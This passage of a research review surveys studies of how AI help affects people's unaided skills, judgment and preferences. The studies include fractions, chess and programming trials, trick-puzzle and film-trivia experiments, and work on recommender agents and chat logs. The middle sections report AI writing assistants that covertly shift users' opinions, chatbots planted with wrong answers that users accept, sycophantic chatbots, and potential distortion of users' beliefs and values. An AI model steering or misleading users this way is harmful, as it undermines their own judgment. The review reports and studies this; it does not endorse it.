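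Contractor and Reyes combined their results with those of 13 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 SD on unaided tests. They included only experiments that tested students and had a group without AI, so the average leaves out several of the worst results, which came from the developers who learned a new library, the online adults who solved fractions and the chess players. The average describes students using AI to study, and is only weak evidence about people who use AI to get through a task.

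### Asking for answers or asking for explanations

How people use the AI might explain why the results differ so much. After their second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group what they had mainly used it for. The 61% who said they had asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems without AI. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% solved by people who had never had AI. The skip rate was 13% for those who asked for answers and 5% for those who asked for hints.

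People chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have been keener or better at fractions to begin with, so the comparison doesn't establish that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints doesn't. The remaining 12% of the AI group, who said they hadn't used the AI at all, solved 89% of the final problems, while the control group, which had also worked without AI, solved 77%. The AI can hardly have improved the skills of people who didn't use it, so they were probably stronger or more determined from the start, even though a pretest of three easy problems had found no significant difference between the groups.

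A rough calculation can correct for part of this. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the control group should also contain about 12% who would have ignored the AI and solved 89% of the problems. For the control group to average 77%, everyone else in it must have averaged about 75%. The people who did use the AI averaged about 68%, so using it seems to have lowered their average by about seven percentage points. The calculation can't show how much of that drop came from people who asked for answers and how much from people who asked for hints, because no one can tell which members of the control group would have asked for which.

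Contractor and Reyes found a similar split when they sorted students by their ChatGPT logs. On a knowledge test a week later, students who had used it to explain things scored 0.29 SD above the control group, and those who had used it to write for them scored 0.19 SD above. With only a few dozen students in each group, that difference could easily be chance. The difference in essay quality was larger, because students who had let ChatGPT write for them lost their whole advantage when they had to write alone. The students also chose how to use ChatGPT, rather than being randomly assigned to one use.

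In the logic-puzzle study, people who spent more of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more, while the number of requests made no difference. Wu and colleagues point out that this is only an association. The same caution applies to the chess trial's finding that the damage came from requests about positions that were hard but within the student's reach, because the students chose when to ask for help. The finding does fit the theory of desirable difficulties well.

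Trials in which researchers assigned the kind of help people got provide stronger evidence, but their results are mixed. The guided tutor in Turkey avoided most of the open chatbot's harm. In a trial by Hou and colleagues, which Contractor and Reyes summarise, 95 undergraduates studied construction engineering. Students who used AI with a framework for prompting it scored 0.86 SD higher on an unaided test than students with only the lecture slides, while those who used AI without the framework scored 0.09 SD higher. But in a trial by Bassner and colleagues, 275 programming students worked with a tutor that gave structured help, with ordinary ChatGPT or with no AI. Both kinds of AI improved students' work on the exercise but did not affect how much they learned.

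An AI can also give too little help. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which some got direct advice from an AI on how to improve their work, while others got only questions that prompted them to reflect on it. Those who got advice had about three times the odds of revising their work, and novices who got only questions often didn't know what to do with them. In another trial that Fan describes, 968 people practised communicating with empathy, doing all the work themselves while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 SD.

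### What random access can and can't show

Fan distinguishes the condition that researchers assign, such as a sidebar that gives answers or one that gives hints, from how the person and the AI then share the thinking. Researchers can randomise only the condition. Someone given hints may click through them without thinking until the last one gives the answer away, and someone given a full solution may check every line.

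What they want to know is how the help changes unaided ability. Fan writes this as

ΔK = K₁ − K₀,

where K₀ is what someone can do alone beforehand and K₁ is what they can do alone afterwards, ideally after a delay and on new kinds of problem. A trial that assigns access by chance shows how access affects ΔK in people like its participants. It doesn't show how ΔK depends on who did the thinking.

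Only about 67% of the students whom Contractor and Reyes allowed to use ChatGPT did so on the account provided, and the gain of 0.27 SD is an average over all of them, including those who didn't. If access made no difference to the students who didn't use it, the gain among users was 0.27 ÷ 0.67, or about 0.40 SD. A university deciding whether to allow AI needs the 0.27 figure, because it can't make students use it, while 0.40 is more relevant to a student deciding whether to open ChatGPT. Neither figure shows whether that student should ask for an explanation or a draft.

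The largest sources of data on AI use don't measure learning, a wider problem that Fan calls the stock-formation gap. The "stock" is ability that people already have, and "formation" is the process of acquiring it. The same person can be doing both. The newcomer might be an experienced accountant who uses AI to speed up familiar work, but a beginner at judging rents. Companies' records cover millions of conversations, but they come largely from skilled work and don't show what people can do afterwards without AI. The trials do measure that, but on far fewer people. Most of those Fan reviewed had about a thousand participants or fewer, and even the trial across 19 universities covers only a small range of subjects.

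Fan argues that nobody can currently tell whether AI is eroding people's skills in general, because the records of use lack unaided tests and the trials are too small. Fan proposes randomly assigning consenting students to an assistant that gives answers, hints, feedback on an attempt or only an assessment of it, then linking their records of use to later tests taken without AI. Because the effects in everyday use may be as small as 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, such a study would need thousands of students.

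This gap is wider for preferences. A company's records can show that the newcomer accepted 50 restaurant bookings in a row, but no trial in this section tested whether people could choose well for themselves after accepting suggestions for a while.

### How long the effects last

Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI, so they don't know whether the harm would have lasted until the next day or would grow over months of daily use. Contractor and Reyes waited a week before testing people, but those people had only one learning session. In a trial by Barcaui, included in Fan's review, 120 students took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had been free to use a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way, and the shock of losing the AI can't explain a gap that remains after six weeks.

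The chess trial and the university trial both ran for whole terms but had opposite results. The chess students could ask for the best move whenever they liked, and did so more and more often. The university teachers could keep adjusting their tools, and mostly made students try first. None of these trials followed people through years of use. Evidence that doctors may lose a skill after routine work with AI comes from observing them, not from a randomised trial.

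The results also become harder to apply as models change. Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4, and Contractor and Reyes used GPT-4o in spring 2025. Newer models explain things better but can also do far more of the work, so both the gains and the losses could be larger now. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that the pace of change was one reason for studying chess, where the AI stays the same long enough to test.

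### Whether sudden withdrawal is a fair test

In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, the AI disappeared without warning while nothing changed for the control group, so the interruption alone might have put people off. In the later experiments, the control group also lost a sidebar, and the people who had used AI still did worse. But that sidebar held only solutions the control group had already seen or general advice on taking tests, so losing it was a much smaller shock than losing something that does all your work.

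The control group had also just solved a series of problems alone, so they were warmed up, while many people in the AI group hadn't worked anything out for ten minutes. A few unaided practice problems before the test, or a test the next day, would help show whether people had lost ability or just weren't warmed up.

Knowing that a test is coming may also affect how much people learn. In the picture-copying experiment, students who were forced to offload remembered much more if they knew that there would be a memory test. Contractor and Reyes's students knew that the first session would include a test on what they had learned, and the Berlin students knew about theirs. Both groups could earn money for correct answers, whereas Liu and colleagues paid people the same however they did. The warnings and payments might help explain why students learned more with AI in the Berlin experiment and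 in Contractor and Reyes's, while people in Liu and colleagues' experiment did worse after using it. None of the three experiments tested this by varying the warning or the payment.

Whether a fair test should give people warning before removing the AI depends on the situation it represents. A test without warning is realistic for someone whose assistant fails in the middle of negotiating a lease. It would overstate the loss for someone who plans to cancel their AI subscription next month, because they can practise first.

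### If the AI stays available

Some people may never need to work without AI. If the newcomer can always ask whether a rent is fair and get the right answer, it may matter very little that they can't judge it alone. Many adults have stopped practising long division for the same reason. On this view, the trials measure a loss that people might accept in return for better results or more time for other things.

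Liu and colleagues reply that some simple skills are steps towards harder ones. A pupil who can't handle fractions will struggle with algebra, even if no adult ever needs to multiply fractions by hand. This argument gives more reason to protect children's practice than to worry about the adults in the experiments, who had already been through school.

A different reason applies to people responsible for what the AI produces. According to Wu and colleagues, the skills that suffered in Shen and Tamkin's trial included understanding the concepts, reading code and finding errors in it. Programmers need those skills to check code even if an AI writes all of it. As AI makes fewer mistakes, there will be less to correct, but the remaining mistakes may be harder for someone with weak skills to spot.

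People may also misjudge how well they would cope alone. Wu and colleagues used people's performance in the middle of the experiment to predict their performance at the end. The predictions were slightly too low for people who hadn't asked the AI for help and too high for people who had. An employer who sees only work done with AI could likewise overestimate people when deciding whom to trust with a problem the AI can't solve.

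A trial could test whether unaided skill matters when people still have the AI. Half of the participants would practise with AI and half without it, and then everyone would take a final test with the AI, on problems it sometimes gets wrong. If the people who had practised alone caught more of its errors, their skill would be worth having even when the AI is available. If both groups did equally well, the remaining reasons to practise alone would be that the AI is sometimes unavailable and that people value being able to do something themselves.

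## Experiments on judgments and personal choices made with AI

Practising without AI could help people catch its mistakes, but only if they check its answers. Experiments on judgment have tested how often people check by giving them AI answers that the researchers knew were wrong. This is harder with personal choices, because nobody else knows which film someone ought to prefer, so most of those experiments compare AI agents' choices with people's.

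### Accepting a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. For example, if the newcomer's rent and service charge total $1,100 a month, and the rent is $1,000 more than the charge, many people first think the charge is $100. It is actually $50, which makes the rent $1,050.

In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles of this kind in a laboratory. About two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that appeared beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, picked at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It added a short explanation to each answer.

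People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71% of the puzzles it answered correctly and about 32% of those it answered incorrectly. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer about 80% of the time.

That 80% overstates how often the chatbot misled people. Because they often didn't consult it, they adopted its answer on only about 42% of the puzzles it would have got wrong. They would have got some of those wrong anyway, since the chatbot's mistake was the one people tend to make by themselves. Accuracy on these puzzles was 14 percentage points lower than without a chatbot. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, their accuracy fell by about 27 points, which means that, on balance, its wrong answers turned a right answer into a wrong one about a quarter of the time they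 consulted it.

Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, even though about half of its answers were wrong. In a later experiment, people rated their confidence after every puzzle and were about as sure when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people keep reasoning and use a tool for part of the work. But the experiments recorded people's answers and not how carefully they checked the AI's, so they can't distinguish someone who studied the explanation and missed the flaw from someone who copied the answer without reading it. Trusting the chatbot could also be reasonable for someone who has found chatbots reliable, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to an AI isn't always irrational.

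Their third experiment tested whether people would become more selective if they could find out that the chatbot made mistakes. Half of the 450 participants learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right, and earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, compared with 20% for the other participants. But they solved only 46% of the puzzles on which it was wrong, while people with the same feedback and rewards solved 64% when they had no chatbot.

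In the second experiment, an accurate chatbot helped participants who had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, they were right 33% of the time. Those who used it at least twice were right 71% of the time when it gave correct answers and 12% when it gave wrong ones.

Shaw and Nave's experiments measured the answers people gave to seven trick questions when a chatbot was available. They didn't test whether using the chatbot had made anyone better or worse at such puzzles. Experiments this limited also can't establish Shaw and Nave's claim, reported by Wharton Executive Education (2026), that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do.

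### Saying "I don't know"

Part of good judgment is recognising when you don't know enough to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

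The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, because a language model is likely to make up answers about them. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost every question wrong. In the first experiment, participants could ask the model the questions directly, but it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. In the later experiments, the researchers showed participants wrong answers saved from the first.

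In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 3%. Among participants in the later experiments with no money at stake, those without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and those with it got 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, AI raised it from 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake.

The AI must have led some people to abandon answers they would have got right. Guessing more often can't explain why people got fewer questions right, because guessing on questions they would otherwise have declined could only have added correct answers.

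Whether it is sensible to rely on an adviser depends on what people can expect beforehand, so the bad advice doesn't prove Marcoccia and colleagues' claim that people can't have been delegating sensibly. Someone whose usual chatbot gets most facts right has some reason to trust one about a film. The experiments show what happens when the AI is almost always wrong. When the researchers tried the questions on three leading models, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. People who use better models might still stop saying "I don't know", but this would lead to fewer mistakes.

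In the fourth experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under these rules, answering is worthwhile only if you are more likely to be right than wrong. Participants without AI declined 41% of the questions and got 27% right, which works out to an average loss of about 3 cents over the six questions. Participants with AI declined 8% and got 16% right, an average loss of about 36 cents.

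The money made people somewhat more careful. When money was at stake, participants with AI asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when it wasn't, and they got more questions right.

The final experiment is the closest to early action, because the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it. When no money was at stake, participants with AI declined 1% of the questions and got 7% right. In the previous experiment, in which they had to ask, they declined 2% and got 11% right. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different participants, but having to ask seems to have protected people little. They still requested advice on nearly nine questions in ten.

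These experiments measured people's answers, including their willingness to decline to answer, but did not test whether people went back to saying "I don't know" once the AI was gone. They also provide no direct evidence about preferences. The newcomer might benefit from noticing that they don't yet know whether they want a balcony, but these experiments don't show that an assistant makes this harder.

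### Judging before the AI does

One possible protection is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. In an experiment described in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall. They did this 150 times alone, then 300 more times in which they saw a biased AI's answer after each judgment and could change their own. The researchers told them only that the AI was an algorithm trained for the task.

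People changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed. This rate looks much better than the results for puzzles and films, but the tasks are very different, because anyone can look at the faces again, while someone who has forgotten a football shirt has nothing to check the AI against.

Judging first didn't fully protect people from learning the AI's mistake, because their own judgments became more biased after they had worked with the AI. Few other results in these experiments measure what people learned.

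None of these experiments isolates the effect of answering before seeing the AI's answer. Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chatbot before or after thinking about the puzzle, while in the last film experiment the AI's answer appeared whether people wanted it or not. A direct comparison would give everyone the same questions and AI answers, and randomly assign half the participants to answer first.

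### Opinions that arrive as suggestions

Autocomplete can act even earlier, by offering writers an opinion before they have finished forming their own. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant influenced the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

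A team including Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman found the same in two experiments with 2,582 people, summarised in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's attitudes moved towards the AI's position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that attitudes shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions.

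Participants mostly didn't notice that the suggestions were biased or that their own views had changed. The researchers warned people about the bias before or after the task, but Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this influence works. They asked 19 people to write about social media with an opinionated assistant, then interviewed them while replaying the session on screen. The assistant typically offered a suggestion after the writer paused for two seconds. Writers often hadn't finished forming their own ideas by then, so they started deciding whether they agreed with the assistant's. They still felt in full control, because they could edit anything.

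The researchers also analysed the logs of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers were more likely to cover a topic in the final text if the assistant had suggested it, even after the analysis accounted for wording they had accepted directly. A writer could therefore reject all of the assistant's sentences and still write about a topic it had suggested.

These experiments measured attitudes, which are judgments without an agreed right answer. They are better evidence than most that AI can change what people think, because the researchers chose which side the assistant took. But the researchers surveyed participants right after they finished writing, and the changes may not last. The assistants also pushed a fixed position. A sycophantic chatbot, which tells users what they want to hear, might instead strengthen the views they already have.

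### What agents pick for people

*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens to people's choices when an agent makes them. The title comes from the reporter Kashmir Hill, who put AI in charge of everyday decisions and suspected it wanted to "turn me into a Basic B".

Their first study used old data from 1,000 American Facebook users. The researchers repeatedly took two pages that a user already followed and asked GPT-4o to pick one. A generic agent had no information about the user, while a personalised agent had the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their status updates. For comparison, the researchers picked a page from each pair at random.

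Both agents chose more popular pages than the random picks. The difference was 0.21 SD for the generic agent and only 0.08 SD for the personalised one. But the personalised agent reduced variety more. The researchers measured how evenly its picks were spread across categories such as music and sport, using the formula

spread = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ ÷ log₂ K,

where K is the number of categories and pₖ is the share of picks in category k. If the newcomer ate twelve dinners divided equally among four cuisines, the spread would be 1. If nine of the dinners were Italian and the other three cuisines got one each, it would be 0.60. The personalised agent lowered the spread by 0.31 SD and the generic agent by 0.21 SD.

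This doesn't show that the agents narrowed choices more than the users would have. The random picks represent the range of things a user liked, not what the user would have picked from each pair. Almost anyone who chooses by some rule will get less variety than someone who chooses at random.

The second study made the fairer comparison. The researchers asked 348 people to browse 150 films and put 10 to 15 of them on a watchlist, then do the same with books and podcasts. Agents based on GPT-5-mini then chose the same number of items from the same catalogues. Some agents had no information about the person, some had a summary of the person's past ChatGPT conversations, and some had the list of items the person had just picked and were asked to add to it. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the agents' selections differed from people's own.

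| What the agent knew | How it picked | How unusual the items were | Spread across categories | Variety of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | All at once | −1.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Nothing about the person | One at a time | −1.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Summary of ChatGPT history | All at once | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Summary of ChatGPT history | One at a time | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
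| The person's own picks | All at once | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| The person's own picks | One at a time | +0.3 | −1.4 | −0.9 |

The generic agents strongly favoured popular items, as in the first study, but when they picked everything at once, their selections were more varied than people's own. The agents that used ChatGPT histories picked less popular items than people did, so agents don't always push people towards popular items. Their selections were slightly less varied, mainly in how much the items' descriptions differed.

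The last row is the most worrying for the newcomer, because a real assistant would also book one dinner at a time, using a record of earlier dinners. These agents added each pick to the record before making the next, so one pick could lead to more like it. The assistant that kept booking noodles had a similar problem. The comparison isn't exact, because the agents could choose only from what was left after the researchers removed the person's own picks.

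Changing the order in which people saw the options made very little difference. Participants saw the items in random order, in an order ChatGPT ranked for general appeal, or in an order it tailored to them. The only reliable difference was that people with the tailored order chose slightly more popular items than people with the random order. An assistant that only rearranges the options may therefore have much less influence than one that decides. But participants could see all 150 items and had to choose at least ten, while the newcomer never sees the 56 flats that their assistant rejected.

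Both studies measured which items people or agents chose. Nobody had to watch the films that an agent picked, so the unusual ones might have been films people would have loved or poor guesses. The studies don't show whether people who live with an agent's choices learn more or less about their own tastes.

### What people learn from a recommendation

A film recommendation might teach people something about their tastes even if they don't watch the film. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) tested this in a field experiment with users of MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films. Two of the researchers had also worked on the filter-bubble simulation, and the experiment tested its assumption that recommendations give people information.

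For each of more than 1,000 users, the researchers randomly divided the 750 films the site was most likely to recommend into three groups. For six months, the site recommended only films from the first group. The researchers also surveyed users about unseen films in the first two groups, asking how good they expected a film to be and how sure they were. The surveys brought films in the second group to users' attention without recommending them, and the third group was the control.

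Users watched 1.2% of the films in the control group. Asking users about a film raised this rate by 0.2 percentage points, while recommending the film raised it by 1.8 points. So recommendations did much more than remind people that a film existed. They also made users more likely to open the film's details page.

When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them surer and moved their expectations closer to MovieLens's prediction. This study comes closer than any other in this section to measuring what people learn about their own preferences, because a belief about how much you will enjoy a film is a belief about your own taste. But a user who expects a four-star film because MovieLens predicts four stars has learned about their taste only if they would give it about four stars after watching it.

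Watching a film also affected what users believed about similar films, although the evidence is only suggestive. The researchers found no such effect from recommendations. If restaurants work the same way, recommending an Ethiopian restaurant to the newcomer might change what they expect of that restaurant, but they would have to eat there to learn much about Ethiopian food. What they could learn would still depend on what came with the meal, as in the model of food and live music.

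The experiment gives some support to the idea that an assistant can widen people's experience, because recommendations led real users to watch films they would otherwise have missed. But those films already matched the site's predictions of what they would like, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an assistant suggests something well outside a person's usual range.

### Telling an agent what you like, or showing it

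*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared two ways to guide an AI agent that chooses for you, describing your preferences and letting it see your past choices. In the experiment, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent to make similar choices for them. They then chose from 13 new pairs themselves.

Two agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the participant's new choices. One was given only the participant's first 13 choices and was correct 74% of the time. The other was given only the written instructions and was correct 71% of the time. An agent given no information about the participant was correct 65% of the time, so the instructions improved accuracy about two-thirds as much as the 13 choices did. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions, as long as they came from the more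 revealing questions.

The participants' instructions did worse largely because they left out useful information. When Claude wrote instructions based on a participant's first 13 choices, an agent given only those instructions predicted 73% of the new choices. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as the participants'.

Some preferences are especially hard to put into words. Someone might prefer a guaranteed $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The standard economic theory of choice under risk rules out this combination, because the second pair divides both chances by four. Many people choose this way, and an instruction such as "avoid risk" would predict only the first choice. Participants who made more choices of this kind were harder to predict from either source, but particularly from their instructions.

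Participants were also poor at judging which agent would represent them better. When one agent did better than the other, 56% of participants chose it, which is not reliably different from chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

Ellis and Huang measured how well people communicated their preferences, using later choices as the standard. They didn't test whether writing the instructions helped people understand what they wanted. The lotteries didn't involve a new experience, such as tasting a dish or living in a flat, so the results apply best to preferences people can act on straight away.

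An agent that relies on past choices also learns nothing new about the person when it makes the choices itself, like the helper in the bandit model. A person's instructions can also conflict with their past choices, as when someone says they love adventurous food but always orders noodles. When instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, an agent based on Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, while one based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49%. Two assistants might therefore make quite different choices for the same person.

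### Testing what people know about their own tastes

In the MovieLens surveys, people predicted how much they would enjoy films they hadn't seen. A direct test would also have them watch the films and see whether they were right. The six-month restaurant experiment would make the same kind of comparison on a large scale, but using short films would be much cheaper.

Researchers could ask 1,600 people to watch a ten-minute film every evening for a month. One group would choose from a catalogue without help, and another would choose after seeing an agent's suggestions. The agent would choose for the third and fourth groups, but each person in the fourth would have to predict how much they would like the film before seeing the agent's prediction. With 400 people in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between any two groups.

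Two weeks after the agents were removed, everyone would take this kind of test, predicting from written descriptions how much they would enjoy 12 unfamiliar films. The researchers would need to choose the films themselves and include types that the agents rarely picked. If the agents chose them, someone who had watched only comedies for a month might be tested only on more comedies.

The researchers should score the order that people predict, as in the restaurant experiment, because average error can favor people who know their preferences less well. Suppose someone predicts ratings of 9, 7 and 5 for three films and then gives them 7, 5 and 3. Their average error is 2 points, even though they knew which films they would prefer. Someone who predicts 5 for every film and then also gives them 7, 5 and 3 has an average error of only 1.3 points, despite having no idea which film they would like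 best.

Researchers could also let people answer "I don't know" instead of making a prediction. People who understand the limits of their self-knowledge should give that answer mostly when their predictions would have been wrong. This would show whether an agent that chooses for people makes them overconfident about their own tastes, as the AI made people overconfident about film details.

Comparing the third and fourth groups would show whether predicting first helps people learn when the agent still makes the choice. Predicting a rating might affect how much people like a film, so everyone should also rate a few test films without making predictions. Another group could use an agent designed to teach people about their options.

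Even a clear result would apply best to things people can try quickly and often. Someone can watch 28 short films in a month, but may live in only a few flats and hold a few jobs in their life.

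## Records of real use and surveys

Researchers can't randomly assign people to quit a job or leave a partner, but many people already ask chatbots whether they should. Companies' logs of these conversations record what people ask but rarely what they do next. Researchers have also run surveys and compared doctors' unaided work before and after their hospitals introduced AI. Nearly all of this evidence concerns people's judgment rather than whether they know what they like.

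### Asking for a verdict

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about personal matters that have no agreed right answer. The paper says people use AI as an "oracle" when they ask it to supply an interpretation, a judgment, a decision or the words for a personal message. It pairs each kind of oracle request with a similar one that leaves more of the thinking to the user.

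| What the user wants help with | Oracle request | Request that leaves more to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding themselves or someone else | "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| Judging whether something is right | "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
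| Choosing what to do | "Make a plan for what I should do this evening." | "What are some options for how I could spend this evening?" |
| Expressing themselves | "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | "Can you make my email more concise" |

The first two rows concern judgment. The third can also involve preference, because someone who asks the AI to plan their evening lets it predict what they would enjoy. If they ask for options instead, they still have to compare them.

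The researchers excluded factual questions, fiction, business writing, and messages in which people only described their feelings. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assign each message to one of the eight kinds of request or to none. It agreed with each of two human experts on nearly three-quarters of a test sample. The experts also disagreed with each other fairly often, because one message can ask for several things.

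The public data came from two collections with more than 68,000 prompts in total. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024, and ThoughtTrace contains conversations that 1,058 people had with newer models in 2026. WildChat was first filtered for personal content, but only 18% of the remaining prompts fitted one of the eight kinds, compared with 38% in ThoughtTrace.

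When people asked about themselves, other people or right and wrong, they asked for a verdict more than 90% of the time in both collections. But when they asked what to do, they asked the AI to choose only about 45% of the time. Otherwise they asked for options, approaches or likely consequences, so they could still compare the choices themselves, which might teach them something about their preferences.

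### Whether people ask for more verdicts than before

In WildChat, the overall share of oracle requests didn't change significantly. Among personal questions, requests for interpretations and moral judgments became more common, while requests for options became less common. The increase in requests for moral judgments was no longer statistically reliable when each user counted equally. Gemini also labeled too many messages as requests for interpretation, so the size of that category is uncertain.

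Stronger evidence of a trend comes from 52 Americans who donated their chat histories, which held 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's messages with that person's earlier ones. The odds that someone asked for a verdict in a personal question rose by about 40% a year. At that rate, someone who asked for a verdict in half of their personal questions would do so in 58% a year later and 66% a year after that. Requests for decisions and interpretations increased, while requests for options fell.

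Oracle requests, however, stayed roughly flat as a share of all messages, partly because people asked the AI to write personal messages for them less often. The donors sent about twice as many messages each year and 2.3 times as many oracle requests, so most of the growth in the number of verdicts came from using chatbots more for everything.

These 52 people aren't typical. Only 139 of the 932 people who started the recruitment survey used chatbots enough, and for sufficiently personal matters, to qualify. Most of those 139 didn't finish the study. The models also improved over the four years, so people may have asked for more verdicts because the verdicts got better.

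People may also ask AI for more verdicts at difficult times. One donor reported letting AI make decisions during periods of stress, then going back to working things out independently when life calmed down. A month with many such requests might therefore reflect a divorce or job loss rather than a lasting loss of judgment.

None of these trends measures learning. The newcomer may stop asking about restaurants after learning which ones they like, but their log would look the same if they had switched to another company's chatbot. An increase in requests for verdicts could mean that they trust their own judgment less, or that they now make easy decisions alone and ask the AI only about the hard ones.

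The logs also don't show what people do with the advice they get. Two newcomers might ask which of two flats to take and get the same answer. One signs the lease, while the other feels disappointed and realises they wanted the flat the chatbot advised against, as people sometimes do after flipping a coin. Cheng and colleagues accept that oracles can help in this way, but think a chatbot's confident, personalised answer leaves less to interpret than an ambiguous prophecy did.

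### What people think they ask

Before seeing any analysis of their histories, the donors ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly identified their most common kind of request. As a group, they ranked asking for different perspectives on a moral question second, but it was second to last in their histories. They ranked asking for decisions third, but it was the most common.

The errors mostly made people look more independent than they were. When a kind of oracle request was among someone's three most common, that person had ranked it in their bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other kinds of request. Surveys that ask people how much they let AI decide for them may therefore underestimate it.

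Part of the mismatch could come from the labels, because donors may have understood the categories differently from how Gemini applied them. After seeing their results with examples from their own chats, 92% of donors agreed that the report was accurate. This only modestly supports the labels, since the donors were accepting an AI's assessment of them.

Many participants disliked what they saw. Twenty-three said they used AI more than they wanted to, and 19 said they intended to ask it for fewer verdicts. One said that asking AI to help them work things out themselves "never felt like an option". The researchers didn't check whether anyone's habits changed.

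### Warm, agreeable and argumentative AI

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people ask AI for verdicts more than they would ask a person. They had 520 people discuss a decision they were unsure about with an AI. Some knew it was an AI, while others believed it was another participant. Requests for verdicts made up 20% of messages in the first group and 11% in the second. But the AI that played a human had different instructions and may have replied differently, so the gap may not be entirely due to what people believed they were talking to.

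Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, those who had described AI with warmer metaphors were more likely to ask it for a verdict. The odds of asking at least once were 55% higher for each additional standard deviation of warmth. Warm feelings might encourage people to ask, but getting good advice from AI might also lead people to see it as warm.

The evidence on sycophancy is stronger because it comes from random assignment. For three weeks, 1,015 people used either a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed them, one that challenged them, or a balanced one that did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot and 4.4% to the balanced one, but also 5.5% to the one that challenged people.

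Sycophancy therefore can't be the whole explanation. A chatbot that takes either side may lead people to ask for its opinion, although the trial didn't test this directly. The effect was about one extra oracle request per hundred messages, with no sign of growth from session to session. Cheng and colleagues also tried making models' answers less directive, but didn't test whether this changed what users asked.

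### When AI might change what people value

People can ask for a verdict and still keep their own values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 to find those in which users might not have kept theirs. They looked for three kinds of distortion.

Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked on the study, illustrates these distortions with someone deciding whether to quit their job. In reality distortion, Claude gives them false beliefs about, for instance, how well they would suit other jobs. In value judgment distortion, they start to care more about job titles and pay than about the creative fulfilment they really value. In action distortion, they do something that doesn't fit their values, such as sending a Claude-drafted cover letter that leaves out what motivates them.

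Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean deep principles that guide someone across many situations, so their study concerns judgments about what is good or right more than everyday preferences, such as a liking for balconies.

A conversation seldom shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each kind of potential distortion from none to severe. For value judgments, "moderate" meant a user regularly let the AI decide what was right or wrong, and "severe" meant they systematically handed moral judgment over to it.

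About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for reality distortion, about 1 in 2,100 for value judgment distortion, and about 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. Mild potential was more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

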